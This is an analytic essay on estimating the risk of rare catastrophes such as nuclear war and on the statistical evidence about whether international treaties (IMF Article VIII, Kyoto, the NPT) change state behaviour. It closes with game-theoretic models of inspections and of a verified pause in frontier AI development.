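Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use nuclear war as an example in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A risk of 1% a year gives a 63.4% chance of at least one war in a century. Some people instead add up the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%.

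The formula assumes that the risk is known and constant. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average is still 1%, but the chance of war within a century falls to 47%, because raising the annual risk adds less to the century's total when war is already likely. Compounding a single best guess therefore exaggerates the long-run danger when the guess is uncertain.

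Where could a yearly risk come from? No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes 81 quiet years by August 2026. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit. It looks for the highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of so quiet a record:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 81$, the limit is 3.7% a year. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence range, not an estimate of the risk. It is still not very reassuring, because at that rate nuclear use would become more likely than not within 19 years.

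*Laplace's rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives a single estimate instead. After $s$ events in $n$ years, the chance of an event next year is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With no events in 81 years, Laplace's rule gives a yearly risk of 1/83, or 1.2%. The rule starts by treating every yearly risk between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which is a strange assumption for nuclear war. Another common starting assumption, Jeffreys' prior, lowers the estimate to 0.6%. Including 1945 as a year with an event raises Laplace's estimate to 2.4%. The same history therefore gives estimates that differ by a factor of four, depending on choices that the history can't settle.

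Even the best of these estimates would concern the use of a single weapon. A small tactical bomb used against a military base would count as an event but might kill far fewer than 10 million people. A researcher who wants the probability of a global catastrophe still has to estimate how often limited use would escalate to that scale.

### Could a quiet record show that a treaty works?

Suppose that the risk of nuclear war really is 1% a year and that a new treaty might halve it. Fifty years pass without a war. The chance of this quiet record is $0.995^{50}$, or 0.78, if the treaty works, and $0.99^{50}$, or 0.61, if it has no effect. For someone who began with even odds, the probability that the treaty works is now

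$$\frac{0.78}{0.78+0.61} \approx 0.56.$$

Half a century of peace has raised the probability that the treaty works from 50% to about 56%. A war during those 50 years would have lowered it only to about 36%, since even a working treaty leaves a 0.5% risk of war each year.

Waiting longer would not solve the problem, because the observer would need about 585 years without a war to become 95% confident that the treaty works. Even if it did work, there would be only a 5% chance of going that long without a war.

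This calculation understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the observer knows what the risk would be without the treaty. Researchers would also have to separate the treaty's effect from the effects of changes in leaders, weapons and alliances. They can use outcomes to test a treaty meant to prevent frequent harms, such as oil spills, but for rare catastrophes they need a substitute that leaves more evidence.

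### Near misses

The most obvious substitute is to count near-catastrophes. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his car's lights to stop them.

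The political scientist Scott Sagan describes this case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found the American nuclear record more consistent with the theory that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complicated, tightly linked systems. Some scholars held the opposite theory, that backup systems, training and strict discipline could make dangerous technologies very reliable. The Volk Field alarm was itself part of the safety system. Sagan also found that organisations had reasons to hide their mistakes or to treat a narrow escape as proof that their safeguards worked.

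In 2014 Chatham House, a research institute in London, described 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. To estimate the yearly risk of war from such a list, a researcher multiplies the frequency of near misses by the chance that each leads to war. Thirteen in about 40 years is roughly one every three years. If each had a 1% chance of causing a war, the yearly risk was about 0.3%, and if each had a 10% chance, it was about 3%.

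The absence of a catastrophe in all 13 incidents helps a little in estimating the risk of each one. The world would have escaped all 13 with probability $0.9^{13}$, or 25%, if the chance of catastrophe were 10% each time, and with probability 88% if it were 1%. The record is therefore about 3.5 times as likely under the lower figure, which makes it weaker evidence than the letter in the earlier example of process tracing.

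Analysts disagree about whether these incidents came close to war. Chatham House concluded that individual judgment, sometimes against the rules, had prevented disaster on several occasions. In 2017 the French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed 37 alleged crises and technical incidents and credited the absence of nuclear explosions to human prudence and effective safeguards. One disputed case is the false alarm of September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was an error and reported it as one. Some people say he saved the world. Others argue that his superiors would have waited for ground radars to confirm an attack, and the radars would have shown nothing.

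Tertrais is right that an alarm is several steps away from a launch, so the 13 incidents on the list should not be treated as 13 even chances of a launch. But safeguards that depend on a particular officer's scepticism, or on someone reaching a runway in time, are hard to rely on for a century. The list is also incomplete, since we know much less about incidents in the Soviet Union, China or Pakistan than about those in the United States.

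A treaty that makes governments report near misses will probably increase the number on record, at least at first. A researcher who compared the counts before and after would wrongly conclude that a useful treaty had increased the danger. Independent inspections before and after the treaty, using the same definition of a near miss, would reduce this problem.

### The sizes of wars

Another substitute is to study smaller events and extrapolate to larger ones. Whether this works depends on how the sizes of events are distributed. The deadliest wars kill thousands of times as many people as typical ones, so statisticians call the distribution of war deaths *fat-tailed*. Human height is not fat-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

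In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he fitted a curve in which the chance that a war kills at least $x$ people in battle is

$$P(X \geq x) = \left(\frac{x}{7061}\right)^{-0.53}.$$

On this curve, a war ten times as deadly is about 30% as common. There is no size at which wars suddenly become implausible. The same curve fits both small wars and the Second World War, which had more than 16 million battle deaths.

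If a researcher extended Clauset's curve to a war that killed 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, about one in 500 wars above the threshold would be that deadly. But 800 million is nearly 50 times the largest death toll in the data. Raising the exponent by one standard error, to 0.60, would change the estimate to about one in 1,100, and lowering it by the same amount, to 0.46, would change it to about one in 210. Researchers also can't tell from the curve whether nuclear weapons have changed the process that produced it.

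Clauset mainly asked whether the absence of very large wars since 1945 shows that war has declined, as the psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and peaceful stretches like the one since 1945 were fairly common. He calculated that the present stretch would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who used data on conflicts over about 2,000 years, also found no statistical support for a decline. They warned that the average death toll in the historical record probably underestimates the true average, because in a fat-tailed distribution much of the true average comes from very rare wars that may not have happened yet.

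In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård instead found evidence that wars had become less deadly, with 1950 as the most likely turning point. They looked at the whole range of war sizes, rather than only the largest wars, and allowed the distribution to change at one date.

Clauset and Cunen and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Clauset's result shows only that a constant risk could have produced the record. With so few large wars, a test could easily miss a real improvement. Cunen and colleagues get more information from smaller wars, but their method helps with catastrophic risk only if whatever made ordinary wars less deadly also restrains the largest ones. Nuclear deterrence might make war between great powers less frequent but far worse when it happens. Even firmly dating the change to 1950 would not identify its cause, because the United Nations, nuclear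 weapons and the Cold War alliances all appeared within a few years of one another.

### When only survivors can look back

A record with few catastrophes may also be distorted because, if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this bias the *anthropic shadow*.

If 50 of 100 Earth-like planets suffered a great catastrophe, and it killed everyone on 45 of them, historians would live on the other 55. Only 5 of those 55 (9%) would have a catastrophe in their past, although the true rate was 50%. On this view, historians should raise their estimates of how often catastrophes happen to allow for the planets where no one survived.

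The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that no such correction is needed. The disagreement depends on whether people should treat their own survival as evidence. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 50% or 1%, and both are equally likely. In the safer case, 99 planets in 100 are quiet and inhabited, compared with 50 in the other. A historian who counts survival as evidence will therefore favour the safer case by about 2 to 1. One who takes survival for granted looks only at inhabited planets, where a quiet past is likely in both cases (about 99.9% in the safer case and 91% in the other), and so learns almost nothing from it.

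In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but could still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. Thomas's position seems stronger for this reason, though philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

The dispute matters less for extinction from natural causes, because the record is long. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that, given humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival, the risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They tested several models of observer bias and found that the limit held up well. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI have existed for too short a time for a similar calculation.

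Survivorship bias matters much less for most of the catastrophes that treaties address. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive to remember it, so estimates of the risk of such a war based on the 81 years without one since 1945 need almost no correction for this bias.

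## Do treaties cause the results credited to them?

A treaty can last for a century without changing what any state does. Statisticians call a state's behaviour with the treaty ($Y_1$) and without it ($Y_0$) *potential outcomes*, and researchers can observe only one of them.

Suppose for a moment that someone could see both. This table gives the pollution of four invented states with and without a treaty.

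| State | Pollution without the treaty | Pollution with the treaty | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 26 | Yes |
| C | 80 | 60 | No |
| D | 90 | 64 | No |

A real researcher would see only 18 and 26 for the members and 80 and 90 for the others. The averages are 22 and 85, so the treaty seems to cut pollution by 63. In fact it cut members' pollution by an average of 3. The other 60 is a selection effect, because A and B would have polluted 60 less than C and D without any treaty. Writing $E$ for an average, $M$ for members and $N$ for non-members,

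$$E[Y_1 \mid M] - E[Y_0 \mid N] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid M]}_{\text{effect on members: } -3} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid M] - E[Y_0 \mid N]}_{\text{selection: } -60}.$$

The treaty would also have cut pollution by an average of 23 in C and D, the two states that stayed out. Even a perfect estimate of its effect on members would therefore poorly predict what would happen if C and D joined.

### Good compliance with shallow promises

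By the early 1990s, several legal scholars and political scientists had noticed that states mostly keep their treaty obligations, even though other states rarely punish violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that most violations come from vague wording or a lack of capacity, and that advice and money work better than penalties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras whose rehearsals she has cut by 75% make no more mistakes than others, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that her orchestras now play easier pieces. Similarly, if states sign only treaties that require little of them, they will comply without enforcement, and we can't infer from their compliance how they would treat a demanding treaty.

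Downs and colleagues define the *depth* of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that standard, many famous treaties were shallow. SALT II, a 1979 Soviet-American arms agreement, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in CFCs came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Barrett argued in 1994 that the protocol might have added little to what states would have done anyway, though he later credited its trade ban. The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s was much deeper, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers, for example, weighed about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000.

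The START agreement of 1991 is an awkward case for this argument because it cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier arms production is a bad guide to what it would have done without the treaty. That may be true, but a critic could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any deep agreement. Their argument is strongest as a warning against judging a treaty's effect by its compliance rate, which can understate the effect as well as overstate it. A state that promises a 30% cut and delivers 20% has not complied, but the treaty still achieved a lot if the state would otherwise have cut nothing.

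### Does signing constrain a government or screen it?

The best-known statistical dispute on this question concerns a rule of the International Monetary Fund. Governments that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for imports and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments 26% of the time, compared with 76% for those that had not, a raw gap of 50 percentage points.

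Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, controlled for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, and estimated that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. On this account, acceptance *constrains* a government because investors would punish it for breaking a legal promise.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that a government's commitment to open markets affects both whether it signs and how it behaves, and nobody can measure it directly. The IMF also tended to urge countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years *before* signing. So the article might mainly *screen* countries, like an entrance exam that admits students who were already good.

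To separate the two, von Stein jointly estimated three equations, for whether a country signs, whether signatories restrict payments, and whether non-signatories do. The model allows unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with unmeasured influences on restrictions. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured influences that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect from the second year on.

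Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, gave von Stein two replies that seem right. First, a treaty can both screen and constrain, because a government that meant its promise may still be tempted to break it in a crisis. Second, selection explained little of the drop from 27 points to 13. They changed one feature of von Stein's model at a time and found that most of the drop came from how the model represented the time since a country's last restriction. When they represented time the same way in Simmons's original model, which did not correct for unmeasured selection, the estimate was 12.4 points, compared with 12.9 in von Stein's.

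They then used *matching*, which pairs each country that signed with a very similar one that didn't. They found good partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66 six-year periods in which a country signed. The partners had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar scores on rough measures of political will, such as membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

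| How the researchers handled selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 points |
| Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| A model of unmeasured differences | 13 points at first, then almost none |
| Matching on measured differences | 24 points (range 4 to 43) |

Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure from research on American voters. Two political scientists used matching to compare people who were on a list for get-out-the-vote phone calls but were never called with people who were never on the list. Neither group received a call, so the true effect was zero, but matching produced a 5.6% gap in turnout.

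Braumoeller and colleagues reanalysed the IMF data with a model that allows for unmeasured influences but makes looser assumptions about their distribution. They found both screening and constraint, with a constraining effect that was smaller than Simmons had reported but lasted much longer. This is probably the fairest reading of the evidence so far. Reaching it took four papers and nearly two decades for one article of one treaty, with far better data than exist for any treaty on catastrophic risk.

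### Comparing changes instead of levels

*Difference-in-differences* deals with selection by comparing how much members and non-members change. It needs only four numbers. These are invented.

| | Pollution before | Pollution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Non-members | 120 | 115 | −5 |

Members polluted less from the start, so comparing the levels afterwards would give the treaty credit for an old difference. The method subtracts one change from the other:

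$$(85 - 100) - (115 - 120) = -10.$$

The estimate is right only if members' pollution would have fallen by 5 without the treaty, as non-members' did. This is the *parallel-trends assumption*. If members would have cut their pollution by 12 anyway, the treaty's effect was a fall of 3, not 10. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe what members would have done without the treaty, but they can check whether pollution in the two groups was moving in parallel beforehand.

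The IMF case seems to fail this check, since future signatories were removing restrictions years before they signed. But Simmons and Hopkins argue that governments may comply in advance because they plan to sign. The early change would then be part of the treaty's effect, and a researcher who used the year before signing as the baseline would leave it out. von Stein doubts this, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing, which is strange for a government trying to build a reputation. The early drop was also much smaller in one of the matched samples, from 70.5% to 65.9%. The method can therefore exaggerate or understate a treaty's effect, depending on why the downward trend happened.

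Another problem arises because states join treaties in different years. A common version of the method includes early members in the comparison group for later ones. If a treaty's effect grows with time, pollution in the early members is still falling because of the treaty, so the comparison underestimates the effect on later members and can even give it the wrong sign. Econometricians worked this out in detail only around 2020, so older studies of treaties may be biased in this way. Comparing new members only with states that have not yet joined avoids the problem.

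### Building a country that never joined

Often no single non-member resembles a member closely enough for a good comparison. *Synthetic control*, which the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues developed, instead compares the member with a weighted average of several non-members. The researcher chooses weights that add up to 1 and make the average track the member's record before the treaty as closely as possible. In this invented example, giving each non-member a weight of one half matches that record exactly.

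| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member P | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| Non-member Q | 110 | 116 | 122 | 130 |
| Synthetic member (½ P + ½ Q) | 100 | 104 | 108 | 113 |
| Real member | 100 | 104 | 108 | 105 |

The estimated effect is 105 − 113 = −8. To judge whether a gap of 8 could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the analysis for each non-member, pretending that it joined. If several non-members show gaps as large, the original gap is not convincing evidence that the treaty had an effect.

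Economists have used this approach to study the Kyoto Protocol, whose limits on greenhouse gases applied from 2008 to 2012. In 2017 Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler built synthetic versions of individual countries and found very little evidence that binding targets had reduced emissions among the major emitters that accepted them. In 2019 Nada Maamoun estimated that countries with targets emitted about 7% less than they would have without Kyoto. Maamoun used a generalised version of the method, which estimates worldwide influences on emissions and allows their effects to differ between countries.

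Both results depend on a weak pool of comparison countries. Almost every rich country except the United States accepted a target, so the pool consists largely of developing countries whose emissions were rising fast for unrelated reasons. The financial crisis also complicates the comparison, because it began just as the limits took effect and hit many of the countries with targets especially hard. An effect of 7% is plausible, but zero would not be very surprising.

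Even if the 7% estimate is right, it covers only emissions inside the countries with targets, while the climate responds to the world's total. If steelmaking moves from a member to a non-member, the member's emissions fall and the non-member's rise, and both changes make the treaty look more effective. For example, if members cut their emissions by 10 units and non-members' emissions rise by 5 as a result, difference-in-differences gives an effect of −15, although world emissions have fallen by only 5. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found signs of this shift in 2012. They estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions in countries with targets by about 7% but left those countries' carbon footprints, which include emissions from producing imported goods, unchanged.

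### Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept states from the bomb?

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the closest this literature comes to catastrophic risk. Its defenders often compare today's nine nuclear powers with the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 could exist by the 1970s. But Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, so his forecast doesn't establish how many there would have been without the treaty. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is stronger evidence, but selection could explain part of it, because India, Israel and Pakistan, which all wanted the option of a bomb, never joined, and North Korea left before its first test.

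Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed selection in a 2016 article, using yearly data on which countries had ratified the treaty and which were pursuing nuclear weapons. They estimated how willing each government was to accept such commitments from its record of joining other treaties, so that they could compare ratifiers with similarly willing non-ratifiers. Ratifiers were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held up in many versions of the analysis. Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

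Treaties may change what states do in two ways. Inspections and reports reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing, which makes cheating riskier. Ratification also changes domestic politics, because opponents of a weapons programme can appeal to the treaty.

The measure of preferences improves on earlier work, but it captures a government's general liking for treaties, which is not the same as its desire for nuclear weapons. A state that feels safe under American protection may join many treaties and also have no need for nuclear weapons. The bigger difficulty is that only about a dozen countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1970, so a few judgments about when programmes began can change the result a great deal. Suppose that four programmes began in 3,000 country-years inside the treaty and six in 600 country-years outside it. Programmes would then have begun 7.5 times as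 often outside the treaty. If two of those six had begun just after ratification instead of just before, the ratio would fall to 3.3.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies of the treaty have reached varying results, and asks whether the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no analysis of this kind of data could settle it. The worry is reasonable because nearly every state has joined, which leaves only a handful of unusual countries for comparison, and the treaty affects those outsiders too. Members may refuse to sell them nuclear equipment, or outsiders may feel safer because a neighbour has given up its programme. In either case, their behaviour doesn't show how they would act without the treaty. A comparison between members and non-members could therefore find no difference even if the treaty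 had restrained both.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's result should raise confidence that joining the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty restrains states, but it doesn't measure how many nuclear powers there would be if the treaty had never existed.

### Do most treaties fail?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, as a team member explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. The combined results covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

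The team found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Poirier and Hoffman's briefing on the research, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, adds that some treaties may have done harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less.

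The team also compared four features of treaty design. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Arrangements for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

If that conclusion is right, it matters a lot for any framework on AI, but there is little evidence for it. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties included enforcement, as did two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the comparison is therefore between two environmental treaties and 31 others, most of which deal with different problems. Anything else that distinguishes those two treaties could explain their success. The team did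 commit in advance to comparing treaties by field and by enforcement, in the published protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it didn't go looking for a pattern after seeing the data.

The team's method of combining the studies creates another problem. Some studies measured trade in dollars and others measured torture on a scale, so the team converted every result to a *z-statistic*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-statistic depends on how precisely a study measured an effect as well as on how large the effect was. A treaty that raises trade by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, has a z-statistic of 4, while a treaty that cuts pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, has a z-statistic of only 1.3. Trade economists often have thousands of pairs of countries to study, which shrinks their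 standard errors, so trade treaties may look more successful partly because their effects are measured more precisely.

Combining studies does not remove their selection effects either. Hoffman's team found larger effects at signing than at ratification, and none when treaties came into legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. But the same pattern would appear if governments sign when they have already changed course, as in the IMF case. Repressive governments may also sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic favour, which would make a harmless treaty look harmful.

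Hoffman's team showed that researchers have rarely been able to demonstrate a benefit from treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman allow that many treaties may have been "insufficiently studied", so concluding that most do not work would be too strong. The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a treaty helps merely because states have signed it.

### When does an estimate carry over?

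Suppose that a researcher has a sound estimate for an old treaty and wants to apply it to a new one. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out formal rules for when this is possible. In the simplest case, write $\tau(x)$ for the treaty's effect on states of type $x$, and $p^*(x)$ for the share of that type among the new treaty's members. Then

$$\text{effect of the new treaty} = \sum_x p^*(x)\,\tau(x).$$

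An old treaty might have cut pollution by 30% in states with a cheap substitute for the polluting product and by 5% in the rest. If 80% of its members had a substitute, the average cut would be 25%, but a new treaty should average only 10% if 20% of its members have one.

This calculation works only if the types include every feature that changes the effect and differs between the two groups of members. The old data must also contain examples of each type, because weighting cannot supply an effect for a type that nobody has observed. Finally, both treaties must do essentially the same thing, and a treaty's effect on each member must not depend on how many others join or which ones. For example, a treaty that works because it binds all of a company's competitors may fail if one large competitor stays out.

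An AI inspectorate would make all of these conditions harder to meet. Most of the evidence comes from states that chose to join a treaty, but the inspectorate's success would depend heavily on states that would need persuading. In the IMF data, Simmons and Hopkins used von Stein's model to estimate an effect of 14 points for the average signatory and 10 for the average non-signatory. That gap is small, and there is no reason to expect it to be equally small for AI. No study of the NPT can estimate its effect on a state that gave up a large lead in nuclear weapons, because no such state has joined it.

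For two treaties to be comparable, their enforcement has to work in the same way as well as be similarly strong. If one state raises its tariffs, its trading partners can raise theirs in response. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* notes that human rights lack this kind of reciprocity, since a government gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens in response to another government's abuses. With AI, states could retaliate against a violator by dropping their own safety limits. That threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out would increase the danger the treaty was meant to reduce.

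Technology affects how long a violation takes and how visible it is. A state usually needs years to build the plants for a nuclear bomb, so occasional inspections have a fair chance of catching it. If a company could train a dangerous AI model between two inspections, the same schedule would be much less likely to catch the violation.

Even when the conditions hold, an average can hide most of what a government needs to know, because it can be a poor forecast for particular groups of countries. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* evaluates the effect of adopting the treaty rather than the effect of the tobacco policies it promotes. Worldwide, cigarette consumption fell no faster after 2003, when states adopted the convention, than before. But relative to the earlier trend, annual consumption fell by more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult in high-income and European countries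 and rose by more than 500 in low- and middle-income and Asian countries.

Better data on past treaties can't fully solve this. Suppose that studies of many similar treaties put the average cut in some harmful activity at 10%, with a standard error of 2. The average benefit is then beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose also that the true effects of individual treaties vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15. For one new treaty drawn from the same population, the uncertainty is

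$$\sqrt{2^2 + 15^2} \approx 15.1,$$

so the 95% range for its effect runs from a 40% cut to a 20% *increase*, and there is about a one-in-four chance that it does no good at all (if the effects follow a bell curve). More studies would shrink the 2 but not the 15. To narrow the range for one particular inspectorate, researchers would have to learn why some treaties work much better than others, and then find out which of those reasons apply to it.

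## What can formal models establish about an agreement that does not yet exist?

A researcher who wants to know why some treaties work better than others can write a possible explanation as mathematics. In a *formal model*, the researcher specifies who can act, what they know, what they can do and how much they value each outcome, then works out what they would choose. This requires no past cases, so it can be done for an agreement that nobody has signed. If the assumptions are true, the conclusion must be true. But the model can't show that the assumptions are true of, say, the United States and China.

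### The inspection game

Suppose a state has promised to stop some activity and is thinking of carrying on in secret. Compared with keeping its promise, it gains $g$ if nobody notices and loses $L$ if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability $p$. On average, cheating brings it $(1-p)g - pL$. Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means

$$p \geq \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If $g = 1$ and $L = 4$, the threshold is 0.20, so inspectors could miss four breaches out of five and still deter cheating. If the loss from being caught were only 1, they would have to catch half.

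Monitoring must also cost each state no more than cooperation is worth to it. Suppose that catching every breach would cost each state 2, that the cost rises in proportion to $p$, and that cooperation is worth 0.5 more than having no agreement. Reaching $p = 0.20$ costs 0.4, so both states will pay. If $L$ falls from 4 to 2, the required $p$ rises to 0.33 and its cost to 0.67. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither state would pay for them.

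Inspections also seem like a waste of money when everyone complies. Suppose that an inspection costs 1 and always finds any breach, and that finding one is worth 10 to the inspecting state. If that state decides each time whether to inspect, the only stable pattern is for both states to vary their choices. The other state cheats 10% of the time, just enough to make inspecting worthwhile, and inspectors come 20% of the time, just enough to make cheating unattractive. Doubling the punishment would then lead to fewer inspections and the same amount of cheating. A treaty that fixes the inspections in advance avoids this problem.

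### A pause that gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a richer version of this game to study a pause in developing frontier AI, the most capable systems. The model has a leader and a follower, for example the United States and China. During the pause, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because its progress would slow as it had less left to learn from the leader.

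In a pause that both countries respect, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles only every year because computing power has diminishing returns. If the follower broke the pause after a year, it would start from the same point as before but with twice the research capacity, and would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After two years, it would need only 5.7. The time available to discover a secret advance and respond to it (the *response window*) therefore shrinks even though neither country has cheated.

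Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and succeeds, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time falls back to the race. In the terms of the inspection game, cheating gains 0.7 and being caught loses 1.5, so the probability of detection must be at least

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+1.5} \approx 0.32.$$

Detection must also come within the response window. If monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of $m$ per month, the chance of at least one within $w$ months is $1-e^{-mw}$. For this chance to reach 0.32, $mw$ must be 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring at rate $m$ lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and the pause is worth $2.5 - 1.0 = 1.5$ more than a race. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above $m = 1.5/27$, or 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, the window must be at least $0.383/0.056$,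 or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9. The next table shows how that date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

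| Change | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

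In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, cooperation doesn't collapse at month 31.8, because too little of the pause remains by then for a secret advance to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule.

"Supportable" means only that neither country would gain on average by cheating. If a country cheated anyway, the minimum level of monitoring would miss it 68% of the time.

### Scenario figures

These dates do not estimate how long a real pause would last. Gan describes the inputs as scenario figures and acknowledges that "no evidence guides" the values placed on survival and strategic control, which largely determine the payoffs. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A scenario includes a five-year pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) offers some outside support for the lag, citing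 a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The catch-up time is harder to check because no leader has ever paused.

Gan's limitations section lists several simplifications. The game covers a single review of the agreement, so the countries can't renegotiate it or build trust. Inspectors never raise a false alarm. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever the countries agree, although a real pause might discourage companies from buying chips. Gan expects some of these simplifications to make agreement look too hard and others too easy.

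A more serious problem is that the follower in Gan's game wins its prize by passing the leader's frozen systems, even if it later loses the race to the final milestone. In the model of technical progress that supplies the response window, the follower loses that race even if it cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The leader then restarts and reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Gan points this out and says that the game therefore describes a world in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If only the final milestone mattered, this breakout would gain the follower little.

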